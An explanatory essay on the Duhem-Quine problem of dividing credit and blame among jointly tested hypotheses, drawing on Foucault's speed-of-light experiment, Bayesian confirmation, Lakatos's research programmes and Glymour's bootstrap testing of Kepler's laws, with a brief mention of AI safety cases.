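# Testing central claims and auxiliary hypotheses: the Duhem-Quine problem and its application to AI safety cases

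## What is tested when a prediction rests on several assumptions?

The Duhem-Quine problem is the problem of dividing credit or blame among hypotheses that scientists have tested only together. A scientific theory rarely implies anything observable by itself. To derive a prediction, a scientist has to add assumptions about the conditions of the experiment and the behaviour of the instruments, and often about other branches of science. The observation then tests the theory and these assumptions together. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. The problem is named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Duhem drew it from the practice of physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book. Quine took it up in 1951 as part of an attack on the empiricism of his day.

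The same problem arises in engineering whenever people use tests to argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a developer finds a failure in an AI system, repairs it and tests again, the developer has to say which claims in the safety case the failure weakened and which the new test supports.

The central claim of a theory or safety case is the hypothesis in question, on which the conclusion mainly rests. An auxiliary hypothesis is a further assumption needed to derive a testable prediction from the central claim. How to distinguish the two is a separate question. Imre Lakatos gave a well-known answer with his idea of a "hard core" that scientists agree to protect.

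### Foucault's experiment

In the early nineteenth century, physicists had two main theories of light. In Newton's emission theory, light consists of tiny, fast-moving projectiles. In the wave theory of Christiaan Huygens and his successors, it is a vibration that spreads through a medium, the ether. Both explained refraction, the bending of a ray where it enters water, and gave the correct law for it, which is that sin *i* / sin *r* is constant, where *i* is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular in air and *r* is the corresponding angle in water.

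They disagreed about speed. On Newton's account the water attracts the projectiles as they cross the surface. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so the part of the velocity that runs along the surface stays as it was:

v(air) × sin *i* = v(water) × sin *r*

A ray bends towards the perpendicular on entering water, so the angle of refraction *r* is smaller than the angle of incidence *i*. On Newton's account, this means that light travels faster in water than in air. On Huygens's account, the ray bends because the part of a slanting wavefront that meets the water first slows down, which turns the front. The ratio of sin *i* to sin *r* is about 4/3 for water, so Newton's account predicts that light travels a third faster in water than in air, while Huygens's predicts that it travels a quarter slower.

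In 1838 François Arago proposed using a rotating mirror to compare the speeds of light in air and water, and announced that the result would unambiguously settle the nature of light. Léon Foucault got the experiment to work in April 1850 and found that light travels more slowly in water. In *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique*, a history of the question, Morizot (2023) notes that Foucault was much more careful than Arago, since he declared only that the *system* of emission was incompatible with the facts.

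Half a century later Duhem rested his argument on that choice of word. Let *h* be the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles. Let *a* stand for everything else that went into the Newtonian prediction: that the projectiles obey Newton's laws of motion, that the force on them acts at right angles to the surface and only within a very thin layer, that the mirror apparatus really does compare speeds, and so on. Let *p* be the prediction that light travels faster in water. The reasoning is then:

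If *h* and *a* are both true, *p* is true.
*p* is false.
Therefore *h* and *a* are not both true.

If a prediction derived from a hypothesis *h* and an auxiliary assumption *a* fails, it follows logically that at least one of them is false, but not which one, and both could be. A physicist who then rejects *h* is assuming that *a* is true, and his conclusion is only as good as his grounds for that assumption. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

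Isaac Barrow, who taught Newton at Cambridge, had already combined the projectile hypothesis with a different assumption, that dense bodies slow the projectiles down. When a broad beam enters water at a slant, the edge that arrives first slows down while the other edge is still moving faster through the air, so the beam turns towards the perpendicular. Keeping *h* but replacing one auxiliary hypothesis therefore gives the prediction that light travels more slowly in water, which is what Foucault found. Morizot finds the reverse case among the wave theorists, since Robert Hooke treated light as a vibration but thought it travelled faster in water. For each of the four main conceptions of light put forward between 1637 and 1801, Morizot can name some authors who thought light travelled faster in water and others who thought it travelled more slowly.

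But not every repair works. In 1927 Alexander Wood suggested that Newton's projectiles might suffer friction along the surface of the water and keep their velocity at right angles to it. This would slow them down, but if the perpendicular part of the velocity stays constant, then v(air) × cos *i* = v(water) × cos *r*, so the ratio of the cosines is constant, which is not true of refraction. The historian A. I. Sabra pointed this out in 1954, and Morizot concludes that Foucault did refute the specific combination of material projectiles with Newton's dynamics.

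Duhem also argued that even if Foucault had refuted every possible theory of light as projectiles, he would not have proved the wave theory, because a physicist can never be sure of having listed all the alternatives. Maxwell, for example, later showed that light could just as well be a periodic electrical disturbance. For this reason and the previous one, Duhem held that physics allows no "crucial experiment" in Francis Bacon's sense, one that makes a hypothesis certain by eliminating all the others.

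### Duhem's thesis and Quine's thesis

Duhem limited his thesis to physics. A physiologist who cuts the anterior root of a spinal nerve to see whether the limb still moves can report the outcome in everyday language, but a physicist cannot read any instrument without relying on theory, often the theory under test. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, accepts that the thesis needs a limit but thinks it should depend on the kind of hypothesis, not the discipline. Physics contains laws that an observer can refute almost directly, such as the law of refraction for glass, and chemistry and physiology no doubt contain hypotheses that nobody can test in isolation.

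Duhem thought physicists could have good reasons for rejecting one assumption rather than another, even though logic leaves the choice open. He wrote that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments" and called what guides physicists beyond logic good sense. His example is Jean-Baptiste Biot, who for years defended the emission theory against Augustin Fresnel's experiments by adding one correction after another, but gave it up after Foucault's result. In Duhem's view, logic did not force Biot to give up the theory, but it would have been unreasonable to keep defending it. Good sense is vague, comes to different people at different times, and is clouded by vanity, so Duhem asked physicists to judge their own systems impartially.

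This answer is thin. Gillies thinks the theory of good sense is correct, but calls it more the starting point of an inquiry than a solution. He also notes that Duhem, who proposed the theory, rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity, so on the major questions in physics he had either too little good sense or the wrong kind. If two competent people can disagree so badly about what good sense recommends, we would want to know what it consists of.

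Quine's thesis is much wider than Duhem's. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" he wrote that our statements about the world are tested against experience only "as a corporate body", and that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science, including mathematics and logic. He concluded, most controversially, that "Any statement can be held true come what may", given drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. Gillies objects that Quine makes the group of statements tested together too large. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus from Newton's laws used many assumptions, but none about the habits of bees. Foucault's test likewise depended on many assumptions from optics and mechanics, but not on most of human knowledge.

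Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, shows that the label "Duhem-Quine thesis" covers two separate claims: that observation cannot refute a single statement in isolation, and that one can always save a statement by changing others. Duhem held a limited version of the first claim but did not hold the second. He said that the timid physicist who patches a theory and the bold one who rebuilds it may each be content *if* they succeed in meeting the demands of experiment, but he did not promise that either would succeed.

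The best-known objection counts against the second claim but not the first. Ariew reports that in 1960 Adolf Grünbaum argued that logic does not guarantee a suitable replacement for *a*. The defender of *h* needs a nontrivial revised set of auxiliary hypotheses that, together with *h*, entails what was observed. In the history of the projectiles, Barrow had such a set, but Wood's attempt to supply one failed. Quine more or less conceded the objection. In a letter to Grünbaum, he called the criticism persuasive, said that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial", and added that his holism was less extreme than those brief paragraphs had made it sound.

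Larry Laudan made a similar complaint about a family of doctrines known as underdetermination, which hold that evidence fails to settle which theory to accept. The editors who reprinted Duhem's chapter sum up Laudan's "Demystifying Underdetermination" as arguing that the thesis is either true and innocuous or dramatic and false. His targets included writers who inferred from the logic of joint refutation that social forces largely govern science. Ariew, discussing Mary Hesse's version of this inference, points out that it requires two assumptions. One is that many serious rival theories really are available for the same facts, and the other is that fit with the facts is the only rational criterion for choosing among them. Neither assumption follows from what Duhem showed about Foucault's experiment.

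The name therefore covers two problems. The logical problem is whether the form of the argument (*h* and *a* entail *p*, and *p* is false) can identify the false premise, and it cannot. The epistemic problem is whether a scientist who knows more than the form of the argument can have good reason to blame one premise over another, and the answer depends on what else the scientist knows. Physicists in 1850 knew, for example, that Newton's was the only developed projectile theory of light, and that the several wave theories in circulation all implied that light slows down in water. Morizot concludes that Foucault's result could not settle the nature of light but did shift the burden of proof from one camp to the other. That shift was rational, and it is compatible with the three-line argument above.

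### When the prediction succeeds

A successful prediction raises the same difficulty. The followers of Huygens also needed auxiliary hypotheses to get from "light is a wave" to "light travels more slowly in water", so Foucault's result agreed with a prediction of the whole set. According to confirmation holism, we cannot say which member of the set the result supports, because evidence supports or undermines only whole sets of hypotheses, never their members separately. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, describes how opponents of scientific realism use this view. They argue that if only the whole set gains support, and rival sets could account for the same phenomena, it is hard to say why anyone should believe a particular hypothesis in it.

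Hypothetico-deductive confirmation, the simplest formal account of confirmation, does not dispel the worry. On this account, a hypothesis gains support when its consequences turn out true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), evidence *e* confirms a hypothesis *h* relative to auxiliary hypotheses *a* when *h* and *a* are consistent with each other and together entail *e*, and *a* alone does not entail *e*. Relative to Huygens's auxiliary hypotheses, Foucault's finding that light is slower in water confirms the hypothesis that light is a wave, but relative to Barrow's, it confirms the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles.

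The definition also treats the premises alike. If *w* and *a* jointly entail *e*, and neither does so alone, then *e* confirms *w* relative to *a* and also confirms *a* relative to *w*. The person applying the definition chooses which of them to call "the hypothesis".

A worse problem is that a successful prediction also confirms sets of assumptions that include irrelevant statements. Let *c* be a statement unrelated to optics, such as "Shakespeare wrote the play *Edward III*". Since *w* and *a* entail *e*, so do *w*, *c* and *a*, because adding a premise never invalidates a valid deduction. Foucault's result therefore confirms the conjunction "light is a wave and Shakespeare wrote *Edward III*". This is the problem of the irrelevant conjunct. The logician Carl Hempel wanted evidence that confirms a hypothesis to confirm its consequences too, which would make Foucault's result evidence that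 Shakespeare wrote the play. Hypothetico-deductive confirmation does not follow that rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Theo Kuipers for the view that the problem is tolerable because *e* confirms the conjunction but not *c* alone. His reply is sound but limited. It implies that support for a set of assumptions need not extend to every member, and the hypothetico-deductive definition gives no way to determine how much support goes to each assumption needed to derive the prediction.

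A short theorem shows how little the bare definition demands. Take any *h* and *e* that are compatible with each other, where neither is a logical truth or a contradiction. Some auxiliary hypothesis then exists relative to which *e* confirms *h*. The proof takes two lines:

Let *a* be the statement "if *h*, then *e*". Then *h* and *a* together entail *e*, but *a* alone does not, because *a* is also true when *h* and *e* are both false.

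(The second line holds only if *h* and *e* could both be false, a condition that the encyclopedia's statement of the theorem omits but that is nearly always met in cases of interest.) In the optical example, a stubborn defender of the projectile theory adopts the auxiliary hypothesis "if light consists of projectiles, it travels more slowly in water" and claims Foucault's result as a success.

This should impress nobody because, as Grünbaum pointed out, the new premise is trivial. It restates the result in conditional form and gives no reason to expect it, whereas Barrow had a mechanical reason, right or wrong, for thinking that projectiles slow down in water. Actual defenders of the emission theory did more than the theorem requires, reworking their auxiliary hypotheses until they could recover the awkward facts about diffraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even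 they understood that they were repairing weaknesses and did not claim the kind of success the wave theorists were having. The entry quotes Laudan's remark that "no serious twentieth-century methodologist" accepted the naïve definition without crucial qualifications. The theorem is a good argument against that definition, but it gives little reason to conclude that evidence supports whatever one likes.

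Philosophers have tried in several ways to supply what the definition lacks. Clark Glymour, for instance, replied to holism by setting structural conditions on how data and theory must combine for a result to test a particular hypothesis. The most widely used approach measures support with probabilities.

### Support as a change in probability

The *prior probability* of a hypothesis, P(*h*), is its probability before a given piece of evidence comes in. Its *posterior probability*, P(*h* | *e*), which one reads as "the probability of *h* given *e*", is its probability once the evidence has been taken into account. Bayes's theorem connects them:

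P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* compares two hypotheses by taking the ratio of their probabilities given the evidence. The probability of the evidence, P(*e*), cancels, leaving the ratio of the priors times the ratio of P(*e* | *h*₁) to P(*e* | *h*₂). The second ratio is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under *h*₁ than under *h*₂.

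Suppose a physicist in 1850 gives the wave hypothesis a prior of 0.6 and the projectile hypothesis 0.4, ignoring Duhem's warning that there may be a third. She thinks the chance that light is slower in water is 0.9 if light is a wave, which leaves a little room for something like Hooke's theory, and 0.1 if it consists of projectiles, which leaves a little room for something like Barrow's. Foucault's finding that light is slower in water therefore has a Bayes factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of waves. It raises her odds from 1.5 to 1 (0.6 / 0.4) to 13.5 to 1, so the posterior probability of the wave hypothesis is 13.5 / 14.5, or about 0.93. The 0.9 and 0.1 already depend on her opinion of the auxiliary hypotheses, and Bayesians divide blame among the hypotheses by making those opinions explicit.

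Evidence confirms or supports a hypothesis, in this sense, if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was, even if the hypothesis remains improbable. If she had started with a prior of 0.01 for waves, the same Bayes factor would have raised that probability to about 0.08. The evidence would have supported the hypothesis just as strongly, but she would still have had good reason to disbelieve it.

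With probabilities we can also distinguish between the members of a set, which we could not do with deduction alone. Suppose our physicist gives Shakespeare's authorship of *Edward III* a probability of 0.5, independently of anything in optics. The conjunction of that claim with the wave hypothesis had a prior of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and after the experiment its probability is about 0.47. The claim about Shakespeare stays at 0.5, so the whole increase comes from the wave hypothesis. Further experiments on light can raise the conjunction towards 0.5 but never past it, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable member. Boge begins his own argument for a holistic challenge with this limit: if part of a theory gets no support from evidence that supports the whole, the prior of that part limits how probable any amount of such evidence can make the whole theory.

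Boge proposes that evidence for a whole theory supports a particular part of it only if the evidence supports the theory more strongly than it supports any rival that lacks that part. Foucault's experiment fails this condition for the claim that light is a wave, if the rival is Barrow's system. Huygens's system and Barrow's both implied that light is slower in water, and by the same ratio, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 and the result does not favor either one. The same measurement counted very strongly against Newton's system. A physicist who took it as support for waves was also assuming that Barrow's way of combining projectiles with slow passage through water was not a serious candidate, which Foucault had not tested.

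## What makes one claim central and another auxiliary?

In Foucault's experiment, the claim that light consists of projectiles was central and Newton's laws of motion were auxiliary, even though physicists in 1850 trusted Newton's laws far more than any theory of light and would have given up much of optics before revising them. "Central" has several senses, and a premise that is central in one sense can be auxiliary in another.

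### Entrenchment and probability

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Philosophers now call this picture the web of belief. A statement lies near the edge if some particular experience would probably lead us to revise it. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and finds none. He will give up that belief and a few related ones, but leave physics and logic alone. Quine thinks we prefer to keep the system simple and disturb it as little as possible. A statement is central, in this sense, if no particular experience would lead us to single it out for revision.

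Entrenchment describes how people revise their beliefs. It doesn't show that entrenched beliefs are better supported, since people may also keep a belief because replacing it would take a lot of work. Entrenchment also differs from probability. A resident of Elm Street is surer that there are brick houses on his street than he is of most of particle physics, but if he walked down the street and saw none, he could give up that belief without revising any particle physics.

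Prior probability doesn't identify the central claim either. The physicist in the earlier example gave the projectile hypothesis a prior of 0.4, and she would surely have given a higher one to the assumption that Foucault's mirror compared speeds. People usually test a claim because they are unsure of it, so the central claim is often the least probable premise in the derivation. Priors matter a great deal for the separate question of which premise to blame.

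### Lakatos's hard core

According to Imre Lakatos, scientists decide which claims are central. His *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* assesses a series of theories together, as a "research programme" whose members share a *hard core* of claims. In Newton's programme, the hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that an astronomer also needs auxiliary hypotheses about the positions, masses and velocities of the planets to predict what will be visible at night. These hypotheses form a *protective belt* around the core. When a prediction fails, a rule of the programme forbids scientists to blame the core, so they change the belt. The belt makes the core testable, but it also protects the core when tests fail.

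In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's laws predict. The astronomer keeps the laws, proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, works out where that planet should be, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds the planet, he celebrates a victory for Newton. If it doesn't, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he may blame its instruments, still without doubting the law of gravitation.

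Lakatos thought that a research programme's hard core forms slowly, by trial and error, and that scientists may have to abandon it if the programme stops predicting new facts.

Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom shows how much this sense of "central" can differ from the previous two. Maxwell and Lorentz's theory of electromagnetism implies that an atom made of electrons circling a nucleus should collapse. Bohr set this conflict aside and built a programme on five postulates that contradicted the older theory. That theory was well tested and the postulates were new, so the theory was more central by both entrenchment and prior probability. But Bohr's postulates were the hard core, because he and his followers had decided to keep them while they worked out the details.

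A decision of this kind may be sensible, but it isn't evidence. The philosopher Codell Carter objects that methodological rules are neither true nor false, so people can show that they are useful but can't prove or refute them. An astronomer can follow the rule "do not blame the law of gravitation" for years because it leads to good research, while the evidence for the law itself gets stronger or weaker.

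### What the conclusion relies on

A claim that scientists use in many independent derivations has many chances to fail, which matters for how well supported it is but does not make it central. The law of gravitation, for example, enters into calculations about planets, comets and tides, and if it were false, at least some of these should go wrong. Wide use can help auxiliary hypotheses in the same way. Boge mentions a traditional reply to holism, that scientists can test an auxiliary hypothesis independently by pairing it with different hypotheses. Astronomers correct almost every precise observation from the ground for the bending of starlight in the Earth's atmosphere, but nobody considers this correction the central claim of astronomy.

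The remaining sense of "central" is the one that matters for dividing credit and blame. A claim is central to a conclusion if the conclusion would fall without it, whichever test one used. An auxiliary hypothesis may be needed for one test but not another. If Foucault's rotating mirror had been useless for comparing speeds, physicists could still have tested the projectile hypothesis on diffraction, without the mirror. But neither test would have let them conclude that light consists of projectiles if they rejected the projectile hypothesis itself.

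On this view, a claim is central only relative to a question, so it can become auxiliary when the question changes. Lakatos gives an example from the history of atomic weights. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was a persistent exception, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the theory had no foundation. His argument relied on the auxiliary hypothesis that the standard procedures for purifying chlorine leave a single pure element. Prout's defenders made that hypothesis central by asking whether chemical purification separated everything that needed separating.

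In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions. Chlorine is a mixture of roughly three atoms of weight 35 to every one of weight 37, and (3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5. Stas had weighed correctly, and Prout's rule was very nearly right for the separate kinds of atom. The auxiliary hypothesis, that chemical purification leaves only one kind of atom, was false. (Lakatos admits that he tidied up the story, since Prout himself claimed that the weight of chlorine was exactly 36.) Lakatos says we decide whether a statement counts as a "fact" or a "theory" in a given test. Chemists do choose which statement to question, but their choice did not make the purification hypothesis false.

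### Working and idle posits

A theory may also contain claims that its successful predictions never needed. This possibility became important in the debate over scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories gives us reason to think them at least approximately true. Opponents reply that many successful past theories were badly wrong. A standard example is Fresnel's wave theory of light, which made striking predictions but assumed an ether that physicists have since abandoned. Egg's *What Is Kitcher’s Real Realist Really a Realist about?* discusses Philip Kitcher's answer, which distinguishes "working posits" from "idle wheels". In his view, success supports only the hypotheses that scientists used to achieve it. Kitcher thinks the ether was idle because Fresnel could have made his predictions without it.

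The most famous of these predictions shows what he means. In 1818 Siméon-Denis Poisson, who did not believe in the wave theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which seemed absurd. Waves from all round the disc's edge travel the same distance to the centre of the shadow, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another. Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The derivation needs the distances, the wavelength and a rule for adding vibrations together, but no premise about what is vibrating, so it works without the ether.

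Other derivations fit Kitcher's account less well. When Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, he treated light as a motion of ether particles and required the energy of this motion to be conserved at the surface. The ether therefore played some role, at least in how he reached the result. Stathis Psillos, another realist, accepts that the ether played a crucial part in the success of nineteenth-century theories, but argues that "ether" referred to what we now call the electromagnetic field. In his view, the field has the properties that a carrier of light needed, which did not include being a mechanical substance.

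Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that the physicists of the time considered this possibility and rejected it. Maxwell ended his treatise on electricity and magnetism by insisting that energy travelling between bodies must be in some material medium. Stanford finds the same mistake in biology. In 1892 August Weismann argued that the cells of a body could not differ if they all carried the same hereditary material, but nearly all of them carry the same DNA. These scientists had thought carefully about which parts of their theories were indispensable, and they were wrong. If we recognise idle posits only after a better theory has replaced them, we cannot use the distinction to decide which parts of our own theories to believe.

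Kitcher replies that we are like an author who is confident of each main thesis in her book but admits in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. This is too reassuring because, as Stanford says, these earlier theories were mistaken about their main theses, not about some detail, when judged by later theories. Boge raises a further problem for realists who trust the posits that have survived from one theory to the next. If evidence bears on a posit only through the theory that contains it, then the posit's survival is a separate kind of evidence, about the history of theories, and whether such evidence confirms anything is controversial.

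The hindsight objection is strong against realism but weaker against the more modest use of the distinction needed here. We can often check at the time whether a derivation used a premise, by deleting the premise and seeing whether the prediction still follows. Poisson could have done this with the ether. It is much harder to judge whether any future theory could do without the premise, and Maxwell and Weismann got this wrong. Even the easier check depends on how we split the theory into premises, which is also a difficulty for Glymour's account. Still, if a prediction follows without a premise, the prediction's success is a poor reason to believe that premise.

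### Before and after the result

A claim can be central or auxiliary whether it was proposed before or after a result. Being auxiliary is easily confused with being added after the fact because the best-known bad excuses in science are both.

| | Stated before the result | Stated after the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Central claim** | General relativity, tested on the bending of starlight near the Sun | General relativity, applied to the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit |
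| **Auxiliary hypothesis** | The masses of Jupiter and Saturn, used to predict the return of Halley's comet | The neutrino, proposed to account for energy missing from beta decay |

Einstein's theory appears twice because it came after one result and before the other. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since the nineteenth century, but nobody had measured the bending of starlight when he predicted it. How much this timing affects the support for the theory is disputed, but general relativity was the claim in question in both cases.

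In the comet example, the central claim was Newton's law of gravitation. Edmond Halley had used Newton's mechanics to predict the comet's return, and in 1758 Alexis Clairaut improved the prediction by calculating how much the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. This required the masses of the two planets, which astronomers could work out from the orbits of their moons. The comet passed closest to the Sun in March 1759, about a month earlier than Clairaut had calculated. The masses were auxiliary hypotheses rather than excuses, because Clairaut used them before he knew the result and there was independent evidence for them.

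Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to explain why some energy seemed to disappear in beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. He protected the conservation of energy by assuming that this undetected particle carried the missing energy away. He called this "a desperate way out", and Egg reports that physicists generally regarded it as ad hoc because there was no independent evidence for the particle. By 1956, Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan were testing whether neutrinos exist, so the neutrino's existence was now the central claim. A neutrino that hits a proton can produce a positron and a neutron, which together cause a double signal in a detector. Reines and Cowan found such signals and checked whether anything other than a positron or a neutron could have caused either half.

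An auxiliary hypothesis with good independent support makes a test of the central claim more informative. Suppose a central claim *h* and an auxiliary hypothesis *a* together guarantee a result, and the result has a probability of only 0.1 if either is false. If *a* has a probability of 0.99 whether or not *h* is true, the prediction fails with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 if *h* is true and 0.9 if *h* is false, so a failure lowers the odds of *h* by a factor of 100. If *a* instead has a probability of 0.5, the probability of failure given *h* rises to 0.45 and the factor falls to 2, so a defender of *h* can reasonably blame *a*. Newton's defenders had less room to blame Clairaut's planetary masses.

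Calling a claim central does nothing to these numbers. What matters is whether the result could have counted against it. Lakatos's imaginary astronomer treats the sighting of the small planet as a victory for the law of gravitation, but does not let a failure to find it count against the law. The probability calculus does not allow him to have both. The prior probability of the law is an average of its probability if the planet turns up and its probability if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

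P(law) = P(law | found) × P(found) + P(law | not found) × P(not found)

Suppose his prior for the law is 0.9 and the two outcomes are equally likely. If finding the planet would raise the law's probability to 0.95, not finding it must lower it to 0.85. He may go on working with the law at 0.85, and may well be right to. But if he would have been just as confident in the law whatever the telescope showed, finding the planet gives him no more reason to believe the law.

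## How did Glymour decide which hypothesis a result tests?

Scientists often describe an experiment as a test of one hypothesis, even though they need a lot of other theory to interpret it. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that they are often right and that confirmation holism is therefore wrong. He thought we could tell which hypothesis a result bears on from how the data and the theory fit together, without using probabilities.

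Glymour started from Hempel's idea that evidence supports a generalisation by providing an instance of it, as a white swan supports "all swans are white". This works only if the evidence and the hypothesis use the same terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Newton's law of gravitation is about forces, masses and distances, but a telescope shows spots, so on Hempel's account no telescopic observation could support the law. Glymour let the astronomer use other hypotheses to get from the spots to masses and distances, and then asked whether the result was an instance of the law. The astronomer could take these hypotheses from the same theory, and in Glymour's original version could even use the hypothesis under test, which is why he called the procedure bootstrapping.

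### The bootstrap condition

Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, gives a simplified version of the definition. Evidence *e* confirms a hypothesis *h* with respect to a theory *T* if four conditions hold:

1. *e* and *h* together are consistent with *T*.
2. From *e*, with the help of hypotheses in *T*, one can compute a value for every quantity that occurs in *h*.
3. These values, together with *e*, give an instance of *h*.
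4. Other possible data, put through the same computations, would have given a counterinstance of *h*.

A "quantity" can be something other than a number, such as whether a bird is black, which has the values "yes" and "no". Condition 4 excludes computations that would have favoured *h* whatever the data were. The other data in that condition must be possible in an ordinary sense, such as a reading that the instrument could have shown.

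A small example from van Fraassen, in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, shows how this works. A theory consists of three equations, in which *A*, *B* and *C* are measurable and *x*, *u* and *z* are not:

*A* = *x* + *u*
*B* = *u* − *z*
*C* = *x* + *z*

Suppose an experimenter measures *A* = 3, *B* = 4 and *C* = −1, and wants to test the equation for *C*. Subtracting the equation for *B* from the equation for *A* gives *x* + *z* = *A* − *B* = −1. This equals the measured value of *C*, so the data agree with the equation. If *C* had turned out to be 1, the same subtraction would still have given −1, and the data would have contradicted it. (The example is slightly looser than Glymour's condition 2, because the data fix the sum *x* + *z* but not *x* and *z* separately. Van Fraassen calls such evidence weakly relevant.)

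We can use the bootstrap condition to decide whether a result bears on a given hypothesis, but not to rank claims as central or auxiliary. In the example, any of the three equations can be tested with the other two as auxiliary hypotheses. *A* − *C* gives *u* − *z*, which should equal *B*, and *B* + *C* gives *x* + *u*, which should equal *A*.

The example also leaves Duhem's question open. If *C* had been 1, these computations would have given a counterinstance of all three equations, and the experimenter would not have known which to give up. Glymour's condition separates hypotheses only when the data bear on some of them but not others.

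If we drop the equation for *A*, the other two become untestable, because whatever *B* and *C* are, some values of *x*, *u* and *z* will fit them. Adding a hypothesis to a theory can therefore make the rest of it testable. Van Fraassen draws the odd-looking conclusion that we can gain relevant evidence for a hypothesis without new experiments, just by adopting stronger postulates.

### What Mars can test

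Glymour's main example was Kepler's laws of planetary motion. According to the first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. According to the second, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. According to the third, *T*² / *d*³ has the same value, *k*, for every planet, where *T* is the time the planet takes to go round the Sun and *d* is its mean distance from the Sun. The law does not specify the value of *k*.

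Astronomers cannot observe any of these quantities directly, because they watch the planets from a moving Earth. What they can observe is that Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky about every 780 days. If Copernicus was right that the Earth also goes round the Sun, 780 days is how long the Earth takes to gain a full lap on Mars. With an Earth year of 365.25 days, we get

1 / *T* = 1 / 365.25 − 1 / 780

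which makes *T* about 687 days, or 1.88 years. This is the kind of computation that condition 2 asks for. According to Morton (1981), in *Theory and Evidence*, a review of Glymour's book under the same title, Glymour saw an advantage of Copernican astronomy over Ptolemy's here, since observation could determine more of the quantities it assumed.

Observations of one planet are enough to test Kepler's first two laws. Three well-chosen observations determine an orbit that obeys the laws, and a fourth can then be checked against that orbit. The orbit of Mars is only slightly elongated, with an eccentricity of 0.093, but the two laws still imply that Mars travels about 100.6 degrees around the Sun in the quarter of a Martian year after its closest approach. Steady motion would give 90 degrees. An astronomer who found Mars at 90 degrees would have had reason to doubt at least one of the two laws.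 Van Fraassen quotes Glymour as saying that seventeenth-century astronomers could confirm each law only by using the other.

The third law needs a second planet. Here are the modern values for Mars and Jupiter, with distances in multiples of the Earth's mean distance from the Sun:

| Planet | *T* (years) | *d* | *T*² | *d*³ | *k* = *T*² / *d*³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.881 | 1.524 | 3.538 | 3.540 | 1.00 |
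| Jupiter | 11.86 | 5.203 | 140.7 | 140.9 | 1.00 |

(The value is 1 only because the units come from the Earth's orbit.) Suppose an astronomer has observed only Mars. She finds that *k* is 1.00, but any other value would have fit the third law just as well. If Mars had taken 3 years to orbit the Sun at the same distance, she would have found a *k* of 2.54 and had no reason to doubt the law.

She might try to test the law by using her value of *k* to calculate the period of Mars:

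*T* = √(*k* × *d*³) = √((*T*² / *d*³) × *d*³) = *T*

This calculation returns whatever period she started with, so condition 4 fails. For the same reason, a single datum that a scientist uses to compute a constant cannot also test that constant.

The astronomer can use Jupiter to test the third law. She calculates from Mars's *k* and Jupiter's distance from the Sun that Jupiter should take about 11.87 years to orbit, and it actually takes 11.86. If it had taken 10 years, its *k* would have been 0.71 and the third law would have failed. If she had instead used the third law to work out Jupiter's *k* from that of Mars, the two values would have agreed however long Jupiter's orbit took.

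An astronomer who believes all three laws can therefore say that her observations of Mars support two of them but not the third. Hypothetico-deductive confirmation has trouble making this distinction, because it allows irrelevant premises in a derivation as readily as relevant ones.

### Why varied evidence matters

If the hypothesis under test, *h*, and an auxiliary hypothesis are both false, their errors may cancel in a bootstrap test, so that together they still agree with the data. *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* (Douven and Meijs, 2006) says this is why Glymour recommended testing each hypothesis in several ways. An error in one auxiliary hypothesis might hide an error in *h*, but different errors in different auxiliary hypotheses are unlikely to hide it every time. On this view, varied evidence is valuable because it lets us test *h* with different auxiliary hypotheses.

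Kepler had run into a case like this. Before he arrived at the ellipse, he modelled the orbit of Mars as an off-centre circle, with a rule for the planet's changing speed. The model gave the planet's direction from the Sun to within about two minutes of arc, a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon, but it put Mars at the wrong distances. The shape and the speed rule were both wrong, and their errors nearly cancelled in the directions. Kepler found the fault by using a different kind of observation to work out the distances. He could have collected many more directions without finding it.

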